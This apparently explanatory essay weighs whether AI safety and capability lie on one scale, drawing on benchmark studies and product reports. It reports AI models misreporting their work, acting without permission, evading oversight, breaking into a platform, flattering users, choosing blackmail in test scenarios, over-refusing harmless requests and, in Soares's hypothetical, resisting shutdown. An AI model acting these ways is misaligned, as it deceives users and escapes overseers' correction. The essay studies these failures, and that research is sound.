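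One critic objected that "safety range" is ambiguous, because a company that did everything right may be able to deploy a far more capable system safely than it would manage in practice, given how large organisations behave. The critic also questioned treating the range and the frontier separately, since most work affects both. Carlsmith acknowledges these complications and leaves them out for simplicity. This is reasonable as long as some work can extend the safety range by more than it advances the frontier. The most radical critics of differential development deny that any work can do this.

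## The claim that safety and capability lie on a single scale

These critics argue that an AI system that ignores instructions, invents facts or causes accidents is a bad product, so correcting those faults makes it both safer and more useful. Improving its understanding of people also makes it less likely to hurt them through a misunderstanding. On this view, "safety" and "capability" are two names for progress along one scale, so nobody can advance one ahead of the other. A company that wants safer AI should therefore work on making its AI more capable.

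The objection draws on three claims that people often run together:

- Definition: capability means getting an AI system to do what its owner wants, so alignment is part of capability.
- Engineering: the same good design that makes a product work also makes it safe, as with a bridge.
- Dependence: safety researchers need a capable system to work on, so capability has to come first.

### What a single scale would require

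Suppose researchers can give every AI system a score for safety, S, and a score for capability, C. Then

S = a + bC + e.

Here a is the starting level of safety, b is the change in safety that usually accompanies one more point of capability, and e is the part of the safety score that capability does not explain. The anomaly-detection example in the previous section fits this equation with a = 42 and b = 0.5. The method that scored six points above the trend had an e of 6.

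If e is always zero, any two equally capable systems are equally safe, and every project that adds a point of capability changes safety by b points. The only way to get a safer model is then to build a more capable one if b is positive, or a less capable one if b is negative. Differential progress within AI is possible only if e varies and researchers can learn to raise it.

Even if safety and capability are strongly correlated, a method could improve safety without improving capability. Suppose a model's safety score is b times its capability score, plus e. If b is 0.5 and capability scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, differences in capability give safety scores a standard deviation of 10 points. If e has a standard deviation of 5 points, the correlation between safety and capability is about 0.89. Yet a method that raises e by one standard deviation improves safety as much as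 10 extra points of capability would. The critics therefore need to show that e is zero, or too random for anyone to use. Evidence that capable models tend to be safer, which the next section examines, is not enough to show this.

Even then, part of Bostrom's rule would survive, because defensive technologies such as DNA screening work without any change to the AI model.

### Alignment as part of capability

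If capability means usefulness to the owner, the first claim is true by definition. A participant in one forum debate gave the example of a chess program. Its programmers intend it to win, so a version that wins more often is both more capable and closer to what they intended. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a study of how AI might develop beyond the human level, suggests that alignment difficulties may also hold back capability in practice, because people cannot make good use of uncontrollable systems in research or products.

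But alignment can be part of capability without being the same thing. A government can expand its hospitals faster than the economy grows, and AI developers can likewise improve alignment faster than the other things that make a system useful. Another participant in the debate replied that alignment would be only a very small part of capability in this sense. Faster chips, better programming tools and the transformer (the design behind most language models) all made AI more capable without changing any system's goals.

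The first participant objected that GPT-4 gives users what they want more often than GPT-3 did, mainly because OpenAI used more computing power, so faster chips seem to improve alignment. But the participants were using "alignment" differently. Faster chips help if the word means doing what people intend. It can also mean trying to do what they intend. In that sense, a chess program that always tries to win but usually loses is already aligned, and a faster chip only makes it a stronger player.

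Usefulness to an owner doesn't guarantee safety for anyone else either. Andrew Critch, in *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, points out that people can misuse every technical advance in safety. An obedient model can help its user write the code for an unsafe AGI, and a truthful one can answer that user's questions. Tools for understanding a model's internals also help developers build the next model faster. Two copies of the same obedient model are equally capable, but a hospital may use one and a terrorist the other. The two copies then have different values of e, because safety depends on the setting.

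The opposite case is a model that refuses every request, which makes it harmless but not capable. *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe* warns researchers against settling for a "safe-but-useless" AI when the hard problem is to build a powerful system that people can use safely. The model that refuses everything is a counterexample to the claim that safety and capability are identical by definition, but it doesn't help someone who needs both.

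The definitional argument does support Guest and colleagues' point that outside funders should avoid paying for what companies would pay for anyway. Companies may neglect one part of alignment, the motives of AI systems. The participant who listed faster chips compared the danger to that of high-functioning sociopaths, who can plan, invent and do science without compassion. Such AI systems would be profitable as long as their owners could stop them from breaking free.

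### Bridges and fusion reactors

A reader of *Safety regulators* made an engineering argument that doesn't depend on a definition, asking how anyone could separate safety from function in a bridge. A bridge exists to get people across a gap, and a safer bridge does this better because fewer people die crossing it.

Stuart Russell has compared alignment to containment in nuclear fusion. Fusion researchers routinely work on containment because an uncontained reaction is useless to them. Russell wanted AI researchers to treat alignment the same way, as an ordinary part of building AI. He would not have needed to recommend this if progress in AI automatically brought alignment with it.

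Whether the comparison fits AI depends on whether an AI system can work well without being safe. A fusion reactor can't produce useful power unless it contains its fuel, but a fission reactor can run for years without a full containment building, as the reactors at Chernobyl did, because it needs the building only in an accident. An AI system that serves its customers well but would behave terribly in some rare situation is like the fission reactor.

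Bridge builders can also learn from bridges that fall, an advantage that AI developers may lack. Another reader of *Safety regulators* observed that people usually make a technology safe because its early failures have hurt them, and that nobody wants to use a product that keeps hurting them. Some people expect AI developers to learn in the same way, and this hope bears on the view of catastrophe as a series of mistakes. The reader doubted that this would work for rarer and more severe risks, whose harm nobody can measure until it is too late.

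Rare failures also matter because a system can improve on average without becoming safer in the worst case. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that mainstream AI research shows what a system can do, usually on average, while alignment research has to show what nobody can make it do, even in the worst case. A safety researcher therefore learns less from a score of 99.9% than from the 0.1% of cases that failed. Suppose a model answers a million requests a day, and a new version cuts its errors from 10,000 to 1,000. If ten of those requests come from people trying to build a biological weapon and both versions help all ten, the new version is much better on average but just as dangerous in the cases that matter most.

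In principle, good engineering accounts for the worst case. In *Defining alignment research* (2024), the AI researcher Richard Ngo compares AI to computer security. Secure systems take different skills and seldom get built unless a team makes security its main priority, though ideally programmers would build security into every design, and most software engineering would then count as security work. Ngo expects the same pressure in AI to sacrifice worst-case performance for average performance.

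A component can also work as intended and still cause harm in use. *Unsafe at any AUC* describes a model that helped allocate extra care to high-risk patients by predicting what their treatment would cost. Black patients in the United States spend far less on healthcare than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated how ill they were. Its developers had worried about bias but did not notice that their measure, cost, concealed it. Predicting costs more accurately would not have removed the error.

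Boeing offered regulators similar evidence when it added a subsystem to its 737 MAX-8 aircraft, arguing that the subsystem's success in a military tanker was sufficient. The MAX-8 version differed in important ways that nobody explained to pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed. The same paper says that scores on tests of a model, including tests of its "safety" or "alignment", are necessary for responsible design but cannot establish that the whole system is safe.

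These examples are consistent with a positive b. The AI Safety Book textbook chapter *Safety and General Capabilities* accepts that more capable language models are better at avoiding harmful answers but still recommends differential progress. The engineering argument gives a reason to expect a rising trend, but not to expect every system to lie exactly on it.

Even if systems become safer as they become more capable, they may not cause less harm. Their owners may put them in charge of more, and this risk compensation can cancel the gain.

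### A trend between generations and a trade-off within one

*There's probably a tradeoff between AI capability and safety* appears to defend the opposite view. It argues that for almost any system that achieves a goal safely, there is another that achieves more of it unsafely. If so, developers who want to achieve more are pushed towards dangerous systems, and making systems safe limits what they can achieve.

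This trade-off can exist alongside the engineers' rising trend. Modern bridges are both longer and safer than medieval ones, but an engineer with a fixed amount of steel must still choose between a longer bridge and a stronger one. The table applies this to AI, using invented scores and a trend of S = 20 + 0.5C.

| System | Capability | Safety | Safety on the trend | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, built for capability | 60 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
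| Older model, built for safety | 55 | 56 | 47.5 | 8.5 |
| Newer model, built for capability | 80 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Newer model, built for safety | 75 | 66 | 57.5 | 8.5 |

Safety and capability rise together from the older models to the newer ones, but a developer with a fixed budget must give up five points of capability to gain six points of safety. This is the safety tax from the previous section. If every developer builds for capability, the published models all lie on the trend and e appears to be zero, even though each developer could have built a safer model. An observer could then attribute the pattern to the technology when it was caused by competition.

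### Research that needs a capable system

The dependence argument concerns the order of research. One forum participant thought alignment work requires a system to align, and that fusion safety research is inseparable from learning how to make fusion work. Researchers who theorise about future AI without testing their ideas on real systems will make errors they cannot discover.

Some people conclude that capability research helps safety. According to the argument in *What are your thoughts on the argument that advancing capabilities could help*, people have to understand AGI before they can align it, and they will learn how it works only through capability research. That research is likely to go more slowly now than it would later, when researchers would have more computing power and understand the brain better. Starting now therefore gives people more time to learn, while a delay could end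 in a sudden spurt of progress.

*Confused why a "capabilities research is good for alignment progress" position* adds that capability researchers encounter alignment problems whether or not they look for them. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with human feedback, produced confident nonsense when users asked about topics it had no information on. A developer who only wants accurate answers still has to solve that problem.

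The argument implies that the level of capability limits how much progress researchers can make on safety, but some progress may still be possible at each level. Two teams with the same model can learn very different amounts from it, partly because one may have more time to use it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) observes that if progress is twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use systems at each level of capability before new ones replace them.

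Suppose studying the best available model raises e by 3 points a year, and the lessons carry over to later models. If developers release a new generation every two years, researchers gain 30 points over five generations. If a new generation comes every year, they gain only 15. To gain as much on the faster schedule, safety research would have to double in speed. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that a race would instead slow safety research, because rivals would put most of their human and AI labour into increasing capability and fending each other off.

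Both sides therefore want researchers to have more time with each generation of models, but they disagree about how to get it. Starting early gives researchers more time if a delay would end in a burst of rapid progress, while slowing down later helps if developers would otherwise race. A government could do both by allowing research on present models while limiting how quickly larger ones replace them.

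Dependence is a much better objection to banning all experiments until theorists have solved alignment. In a forum discussion, one participant proposed that nobody train another large model until researchers agreed on a design that was more likely to help people than to kill them, even if that took many decades. Ngo opposed the ban, comparing it to asking medieval theologians for the correct theory of physics without letting them run an experiment.

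Separating the two fields too completely also has a social drawback. The participant who made the fusion comparison imagined that the fifth of AI researchers who worry most about alignment all left capability work. He guessed that AGI would arrive only 5% to 10% later, because each extra researcher adds less and computing power drives about half of progress. The people left to build AGI would be those least inclined to listen to warnings. This concern doesn't depend on his figures.

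### Whether good goals come with ability

The single-scale view would be much stronger if greater capability also made an AI system want what people want. But Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, much as a brilliant chemist might want to cure diseases or to poison a city. *The Problem*, which argues that building a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous, relies on this thesis, because nobody could build such a system if great ability always brought good goals.

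The thesis implies that logic does not require e to be zero, but it does not establish how large e will be in the systems that companies train. Their training methods might happen to give the most capable systems good goals too.

Soares argues that this is unlikely, because capabilities generalise further than alignment. Many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, so a system that learns enough of them becomes capable in fields far from its training. What it uses that ability for is a "free parameter", and Soares sees no comparable force that pulls its goals towards human ones. Understanding what people want would not be enough to make the system want it too. Natural selection favoured people who had many descendants, and people now understand this, but they still invented condoms and would fight anyone who tried to take away their enjoyment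 of food.

Soares imagines a company that trains AI systems in video games and simulations. The systems pursue goals described in English, let certain characters remove them from a game, avoid wrecking the landscape in Minecraft and answer moral questions correctly. The company concludes that alignment is easy. Then one system becomes able to master physics, engineering and psychology. Its skills carry over to the real world, but its willingness to be shut down does not, because staying switched on helps with almost any goal. In terms of the equation, e was well above zero in every test and became strongly negative as C grew.

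If Soares is right, safety and capability do not lie on a single scale, but that does little to help the case for differential development. A safety gain measured on today's models may disappear in the more capable systems where it matters most, so research would have to find methods that still work after the jump in ability.

His evidence is thin. It is largely one case, human evolution, and he acknowledges that developers can foresee problems and adjust their training, which natural selection could not. He also expects models to keep improving on tests of alignment until the break comes, so good results now are not evidence against his view, which he admits is inconvenient. Others argue that alignment generalises further than capability. Part of the disagreement is about how much autonomy future systems will have and how closely people will supervise them. The evolutionary comparison is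 weaker for systems that people correct all the time, because our ancestors were never told what they were being selected for.

### What the two axes measure

The equation treats capability as one number, which may be a bigger simplification than treating safety that way. *There is no IQ for AI* asks what the axes of such graphs are supposed to measure. One could plot the size of the largest models, their ability to deceive people or their effect on economic growth, but none of these is what people mean by how capable AI is.

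If capability consists of several abilities, differential progress is possible even when e is zero. Suppose each extra point of skill at finding errors in other systems' work adds 0.6 points of safety, while each extra point of skill at unsupervised long-term planning subtracts 0.3. Researchers could then make AI safer by improving error-finding rather than planning.

*Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* proposes roughly this and admits that the abilities overlap. For instance, asking a model to think step by step, which looked like a simple way to get more careful answers, worked on a wide range of tasks and inspired new training methods. In the example above, a ten-point gain in error-finding is no longer worthwhile if it also raises planning by more than 20 points.

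The same ability can both help safety research and make a model more dangerous. *AI x-risk, approximately ordered by embarrassment*, which ranks possible AI catastrophes by how embarrassing it would be to let them happen, discusses the ability to tell fact from fiction. A model needs it to write real alignment research instead of a story about an alignment researcher. But the same ability could also lead a model to write a usable cyberweapon instead of a harmless story about a hacker, in which the code doesn't have to work.

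The meaning of safety is just as open to dispute. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) finds that some researchers and organisations restrict the field to catastrophic risks from future systems, and that many people treat it as a branch of safety engineering, which excludes some ways of reducing harm. A score for polite and accurate answers will probably correlate closely with capability, but a score for resisting a determined attacker may not. People who disagree about whether safety and capability lie on a single scale may be thinking of different measures of safety.

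### Ngo's middle position

Ngo thinks the distinction between alignment and capability is useful for AI systems but confused when applied to research. The single-scale objection combines a claim about systems with a claim about research, but a system's goals may be independent of its abilities even though almost every research project affects both.

Ngo gives three reasons why researchers can't reliably sort projects by their effects. Important discoveries often turn out to be useful in unexpected places, as when physicists studying the motions of the stars found laws that also govern objects on Earth. In AI, "scalable oversight" helps people supervise systems on work they can't easily check. It can catch misbehaviour, but Ngo expects it to become important for producing training data too. Methods for drawing out what a model knows might reveal facts about proteins hidden in AlphaFold, Google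 DeepMind's system for predicting protein structure.

Alignment researchers also disagree about which effects are good. The harder someone thinks alignment is, the more of the existing research they will consider useless or harmful. Most machine-learning research is neither safety nor capability research, because it improves performance on some narrow task and is unlikely to generalise. Ngo calls this applications research, and it makes headcounts like the one in the previous section misleading.

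Ngo proposes classifying research by its method instead, along two axes. One runs from the average case to the worst case. The other runs from engineering, which tries to make things work, through the study of behaviour, to the study of cognition, or what happens inside a model. He compares most of today's researchers to the behaviourist psychologists of the 1950s, who believed science could study only outward behaviour. Psychologists eventually had to study thought as well, and he expects AI researchers will have to do the same, because nobody can deduce a system's motives from its behaviour alone.

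Training ever larger models is average-case engineering, so Ngo puts it at the capability end. He puts agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how ideal agents reason and choose, at the alignment end. RLHF is engineering aimed at an intermediate, "pessimistic" case. Ngo acknowledges that the position of each field is a matter of judgement, but a researcher can identify a project's method without forecasting all its consequences.

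One reader preferred to classify methods as robust or fragile. Fragile methods are good enough when people can fail and try again, but robust ones are necessary when even one failure is unacceptable. The reader added that fragile methods are often enough to advance capability but unlikely to solve alignment. If that is right, a researcher who chooses robust methods favours safety on average, even though some results will also help capability.

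Ngo's scheme suits an individual choosing what to work on, but he thinks the distinction between alignment and capability is far too fragile to organise a society around. People disagree about where the line is, and many researchers work on both sides of it. He fears that a political movement to prevent one kind of research by any means and promote the other would lead to counterproductive campaigns and corrupt institutions. If alignment researchers had to prove that their work had no capability externalities, they would never get anything done, and neither would renewable energy researchers if they had to prove that their work emitted no carbon.

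A critic answered that the uncertainty is lopsided, because solving alignment too early does no harm, while reaching dangerous capability too early might be fatal. The critic concluded that people should not advance capability without an outsized benefit to alignment. Ngo agreed, but he objected to the confident claim that alignment is the harder of the two problems, which he thinks nobody can know.

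His warning applies more to some policies than others. It counts against Larsen and Dean's cap on capability research because companies would have a strong reason to relabel their work for the auditor. Amodei's checkpoints require evidence about a finished model, so nobody has to decide whether the research behind it was safety or capability research. A limit on the total computing power used to train a model also avoids that question, but it restricts some safety research too.

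### Assessing each project risk by risk

Critch goes further than Ngo and rejects the idea of a spectrum with safety at one end and capability at the other. He thinks advances in alignment almost always bring powerful AI closer, because companies immediately use them to release products and build their own tools. He also thinks faster progress could sometimes make people safer, for instance by preventing a sudden leap later. Since no field of research is safe in itself, he advises researchers to work out who will receive their ideas and what those people will do with them.

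A related proposal from the forum debates is to estimate a project's effect on each risk separately instead of asking whether it counts as safety research. The example was scalable oversight. The more accurate feedback it provides makes an AI system less likely to learn harmful objectives, but it also makes AI more profitable, which may bring misuse and arms races sooner. The table gives invented probabilities of catastrophe, small enough that their sum approximates the total risk.

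| Risk | Without the research | With the research |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursues harmful objectives | 4% | 2.5% |
| People misuse AI | 2% | 2.4% |
| Rivals race and cause a disaster | 3% | 3.5% |
| Total | 9% | 8.4% |

The research lowers the total slightly. If it raised the risk from racing to 4.2% instead of 3.5%, the total would be 9.1%, and the research would do harm. Nobody can estimate such figures to within a percentage point, so this method is no more exact than a ratio of safety to capability. But a funder can use it to see which estimate determines whether the research helps or does harm, and which harm to reduce. In this case the funder could pay for the research and support an agreement between rivals, or ask the researchers to share their results with safety teams before they publish.

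## What tests of AI models show about safety and capability

If safety and capability lay on a single scale, ranking AI models by capability would also rank them by safety. Since 2024 several groups have checked this by testing many models for both. Their results show how much e, the part of safety that capability doesn't explain, varies among models that companies have built. To learn whether they can raise e on purpose, researchers have to test a model before and after changing it.

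### How to extract a capability score

The main early measurement is *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), whose title means presenting a gain in capability as progress on safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika were co-authors, and the paper applied the idea behind their anomaly-detection plot to dozens of safety benchmarks. It analysed 26 chat models and, separately, 27 base models, which have been trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. Llama 3 70B was among the most capable, so the results are for models that are now several generations old.

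Ren and colleagues collected each model's scores on 12 capability benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. Because the tests differ in difficulty and in how widely scores vary, they rescaled the scores on each test to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model. If models that do well in mathematics also tend to do well in medicine, this sum gives both tests a positive weight and captures much of the difference between models in a single number. Suppose there are only these two tests, and a model is 1 standard deviation above average in mathematics and 0.6 above in medicine. Each test gets a weight of 1/√2, so the model's capability score is 1.6/√2, or about 1.13.

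Among the chat models, this single number accounted for 71% of the variation across all 12 tests. The share is high because models that scored high on one test tended to score high on the others, with an average correlation of 0.675 between tests. If every pair of tests had a correlation of exactly 0.675, the share would be 70%.

Finally, Ren and colleagues compared the capability score with each safety benchmark, which they arranged so that a higher score always meant a safer model. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings:

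ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)).

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the squared differences add up to 4 and ρ is 0.8. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

### Benchmarks that rise and fall with capability

The table shows a selection of the results for chat models.

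| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, a task used in research on supervising advanced AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
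| GCG | Resisting jailbreaks that software generates | −0.28 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's own opinion back | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues counted correlations below 0.4 as low. By their count, around half of the safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with general capability, and a company could improve its scores on those just by training a larger model.

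ETHICS tests whether a model knows what is right, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure how it behaves. More capable models knew more about ethics but also flattered their users more. This fits Soares's argument that a system can understand what people want without wanting it. Ren and colleagues also suggest this distinction between knowledge and behaviour, but warn against relying on it without measuring each benchmark.

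The weapons result is close to true by definition, because models get better safety scores on WMDP when they contain less knowledge of dangerous subjects, and more capable models contain more knowledge of every subject. A correlation of −0.88 is as strong as one of 0.88, but here it means that models score as more dangerous as they become more capable. A developer can still try to weaken this link by removing the dangerous knowledge from a model and leaving the rest.

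The choice of formula can also decide whether a safety property seems to depend on capability. Calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose model A is right 60% of the time and always claims 60% confidence, while model B is right 90% of the time and always claims 80%. A is perfectly calibrated, and B's confidence is ten points too low. For these models, the Brier score, a common measure in which lower is better, is the squared calibration error plus p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy. A scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24 and B scores 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10, so B gets the better score despite its worse calibration. In the chat models, performance on the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for calibration error alone.

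These results support neither the view that safety and capability lie on one scale nor the view that they lie on two separate scales. In the equation S = a + bC + e, the slope b would have to be positive for truthfulness and negative for sycophancy, so no single line fits safety as a whole. But some of the properties that researchers call safety each fit their own line fairly closely.

### What a correlation leaves open

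A correlation between safety and capability describes how existing models differ from one another, so it can miss the effect of research that changes them. Suppose safety rose with capability in an exact straight line across all 26 models, and a new training method then added ten points of safety to each. The correlation would be 1 before and after, even though every model had become safer. If only the companies with the most capable models adopted the method, safety would rise more steeply with capability than before, and an observer might credit the improvement to capability.

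A low correlation with capability doesn't prove that a safety project works either. It suggests that training larger models has not improved the property being measured, but somebody still has to find a method that does. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation is weak evidence about a benchmark's quality, and they use the correlations mainly to choose problems. If larger models will become more truthful anyway, safety researchers should work on something that growth won't fix. This advice is sensible as long as the trend continues.

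Researchers can use Hendrycks and Mazeika's test to judge a method directly if they keep the model fixed. Even the Brier score can be informative when used this way. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep the model fixed once a benchmark becomes popular, because using a better model is an easier way to raise the score. They prefer benchmarks designed to be independent of capability.

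The correlations in the table for Discrim-Eval and GCG may also be due to chance. If there were no true relationship, 95% of samples of 26 unrelated models would give a correlation between about −0.39 and 0.39. Both results are within that range, so the true correlations may be zero or have the opposite sign. The real uncertainty is larger because many of the models came from the same few families.

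### Studies from 2026

The pattern has persisted in newer models. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with other benchmarks of the same kind. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was strongly negative. The findings held for both the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released after.

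Some of these correlations may reflect the tests more than the models. One question in BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, describes Maria and John going to the gym and asks which one is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other tests of bias. Desai and colleagues report that BBQ is often the only measure of bias that companies publish with a new commercial model.

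Test format also affected how models ranked. Benchmarks in which an AI judge marks free-form answers tended to rank models similarly, even when they covered different subjects. A safety test and a capability test may therefore produce similar rankings partly because both use multiple-choice questions. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked models differently, so the study does not support treating safety and capability as either one scale or two clearly separate ones.

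Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, studied only differences in safety. They collected answers from up to 192 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, on eight safety benchmarks. A single safety factor explained 47% of the variation between models, while three factors explained 77%: strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and a factor for harm that depends on context. A model's strictness was almost no help in predicting its truthfulness.

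Models that refused harmful requests most often also tended to refuse more harmless requests that merely looked suspicious, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. Desai and colleagues found the same trade-off. A company that raises its refusal score may therefore have made its model stricter without making it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The result counts against any theory in which S is one number, including a theory with exactly two scales.

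The clearest evidence that safety can be separate from capability comes from AI agents. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared models' scores on tests of knowledge and scientific reasoning with their behavior when they could act. Models with higher scores tended to do better at customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). Scores had almost no correlation with resisting jailbreaks (0.08). In the blackmail and leak scenarios, Mistral Large chose one of these harmful actions in 85% of its decisions and OpenAI's o3-mini in 1%.

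The negative result was fragile. When the group expanded the comparison from 21 models to 40, the correlation weakened from −0.44 to −0.16, and chance could explain the change. An earlier negative correlation, between two of the safety benchmarks, had disappeared as models were added, going from −0.64 with seven models to 0.02 with 18.

Wang and colleagues also compared models from the same developer, which removes some of the differences between companies. Within developers, the correlation between capability and safety varied in sign, averaging −0.14 for blackmail and leaking and 0.26 for jailbreaks. After the group adjusted for capability, the developer's identity accounted for roughly 34% of the remaining differences in safety on blackmail and leaking, and 57% on jailbreaks. Models of similar capability therefore differed in safety partly according to who built them, which favours two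 or more scales. This doesn't prove that a company's safety methods caused the difference, because knowledge tests may miss abilities that matter for agents.

### The 45-degree proposal

Yang, Lu and colleagues (2024), most of them based at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, recommend in *Towards AI-45° Law* that AI safety and capability improve at the same rate. Plotted against each other, the two would follow a 45-degree line, though the paper allows some deviation. The group believes that safety has fallen far behind capability, and calls the result "crippled AI".

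Below the line, where capability is high and safety low, the proposal adds two limits. The "red line" marks catastrophic dangers such as AI that replicates itself, seeks power or helps develop weapons. The "yellow line" is an earlier warning. Models that have not reached it need only basic tests, and those beyond it need stricter checks and safeguards.

The angle depends on the units, just as the ratio of safety to capability does. A model that improves from 60 to 80 on capability and from 50 to 60 on safety, both scored out of 100, moves at about 27 degrees and breaks the rule. Scoring safety out of 200 instead would change the same model's angle to exactly 45 degrees.

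Carlsmith's safety range makes safety and capability comparable, because it measures safety as the level of capability a developer can handle safely. On a graph of the two, the 45-degree line marks the points where a developer is exactly at its limit. But if safety and capability advance at the same rate, a developer that is already over its limit stays just as far over it. A field that has fallen behind needs safety to advance faster than capability until it catches up, as differential development recommends.

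Differential technological development assumes that safety and capability can diverge, but the proposal provides no evidence that they can. If safety always rose with capability, the proposal would be unnecessary.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the problem of oversight

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 as a model that could handle more complex tasks without help. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

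The model OpenAI shelved did worse than its predecessor on honesty. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* describes cases in which it misreported what it had and had not done. The model also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. In Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, says the model had nevertheless improved on "laziness".

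A less lazy model is more useful to its owner, so here usefulness rose as alignment fell. The same training could have caused both changes, since a model that gives up less easily may also be more likely to push past a limit. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that anything to do with safety and alignment involves "a trade-off". But OpenAI did not treat the fault as an unavoidable result of capability. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company planned to look for the cause, keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour.

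By contrast, another OpenAI model became more capable while exceeding its limits less often. The company introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding security flaws, in November. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* reports that it scored 48.5% on a test of exploiting such flaws, against 32.1% for its predecessor. It exceeded the limits of its task in less than 1% of trials, down from about 5%. OpenAI had modelled those trials on the July incident in which its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

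The results for GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber don't fit a simple rule that safety always rises with capability or always falls with it. They favour treating safety and capability as two separate scales, though the evidence comes from one company's tests of its own products. OpenAI also worries that models may recognise a test and behave better during it, so part of GPT-6 Cyber's improvement might not carry over to real use.

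Greater capability can also make a model harder to supervise. In *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra, the flagship it released in September, "the most intelligent and aligned model in the world". But according to the Otago Daily Times, the company has also warned that the model can sometimes evade human oversight. Both statements could be true. Suppose an older model misbehaves in 1% of tasks and its monitors catch 90% of the cases, so 0.1% of tasks go wrong unnoticed. If a better-aligned successor misbehaves in only 0.5% of tasks but its monitors catch only 70% of the cases, 0.15% of tasks go wrong unnoticed, 50% more than before.

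The successor is more capable and more aligned but less safe, because safety also depends on the monitoring around the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring alongside alignment. New abilities can mean that these protections need to be stronger. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that GPT-6 Astra needed stronger safeguards because, with the right tools and access, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Capability, alignment and the strength of outside safeguards can all change separately, so one or two scales are not enough to describe the case of GPT-6 Astra.

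### Ten alignment failures and what it cost to reduce them

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used fixed models to test how much a deliberate safety project can achieve without advancing or damaging capability, a question that correlations and product launches leave open. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, they built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and asked them to reduce ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a measure of success). For each failure, five automated researchers worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. Each attempt took about 30 minutes of training on a single chip.

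The group measured each failure with three to five safety benchmarks. For each benchmark, it calculated what fraction of the gap between the original score and a perfect score a method had closed. Raising a score from 60% to 80%, for example, closed half the gap. The group then took the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any of them is zero, so the automated researchers could not succeed by improving only the easiest measure.

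The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark that the automated researchers had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the failures, 28 experienced human researchers also proposed methods, and the best automated method beat the best human one every time. The comparison favors the automated researchers, because the people had up to eight hours to propose a method and no chance to improve it, while the automated result was the best of about 150 attempts.

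Any loss of capability was too small for the group's check to detect. The check covered general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. A method failed if the new model's 95% confidence interval on any of these lay entirely below the original model's. On a test of 1,000 questions with accuracy near 70%, each interval extends about 2.8 points in either direction, so a method could lower the score by five points and still pass. The methods may also have damaged abilities that the group did not test.

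Some other methods failed the check. For three of the seven failures that people worked on, no human idea both passed the check and improved every safety benchmark. So some methods carry a safety tax, but researchers can search for others that largely avoid it.

In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 acted as the automated researcher and tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version reached an alignment score of 65%. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The best method used only about 2,400 training examples. The trial covered only the same ten failures, so it doesn't show that Sonnet could replace the full alignment training.

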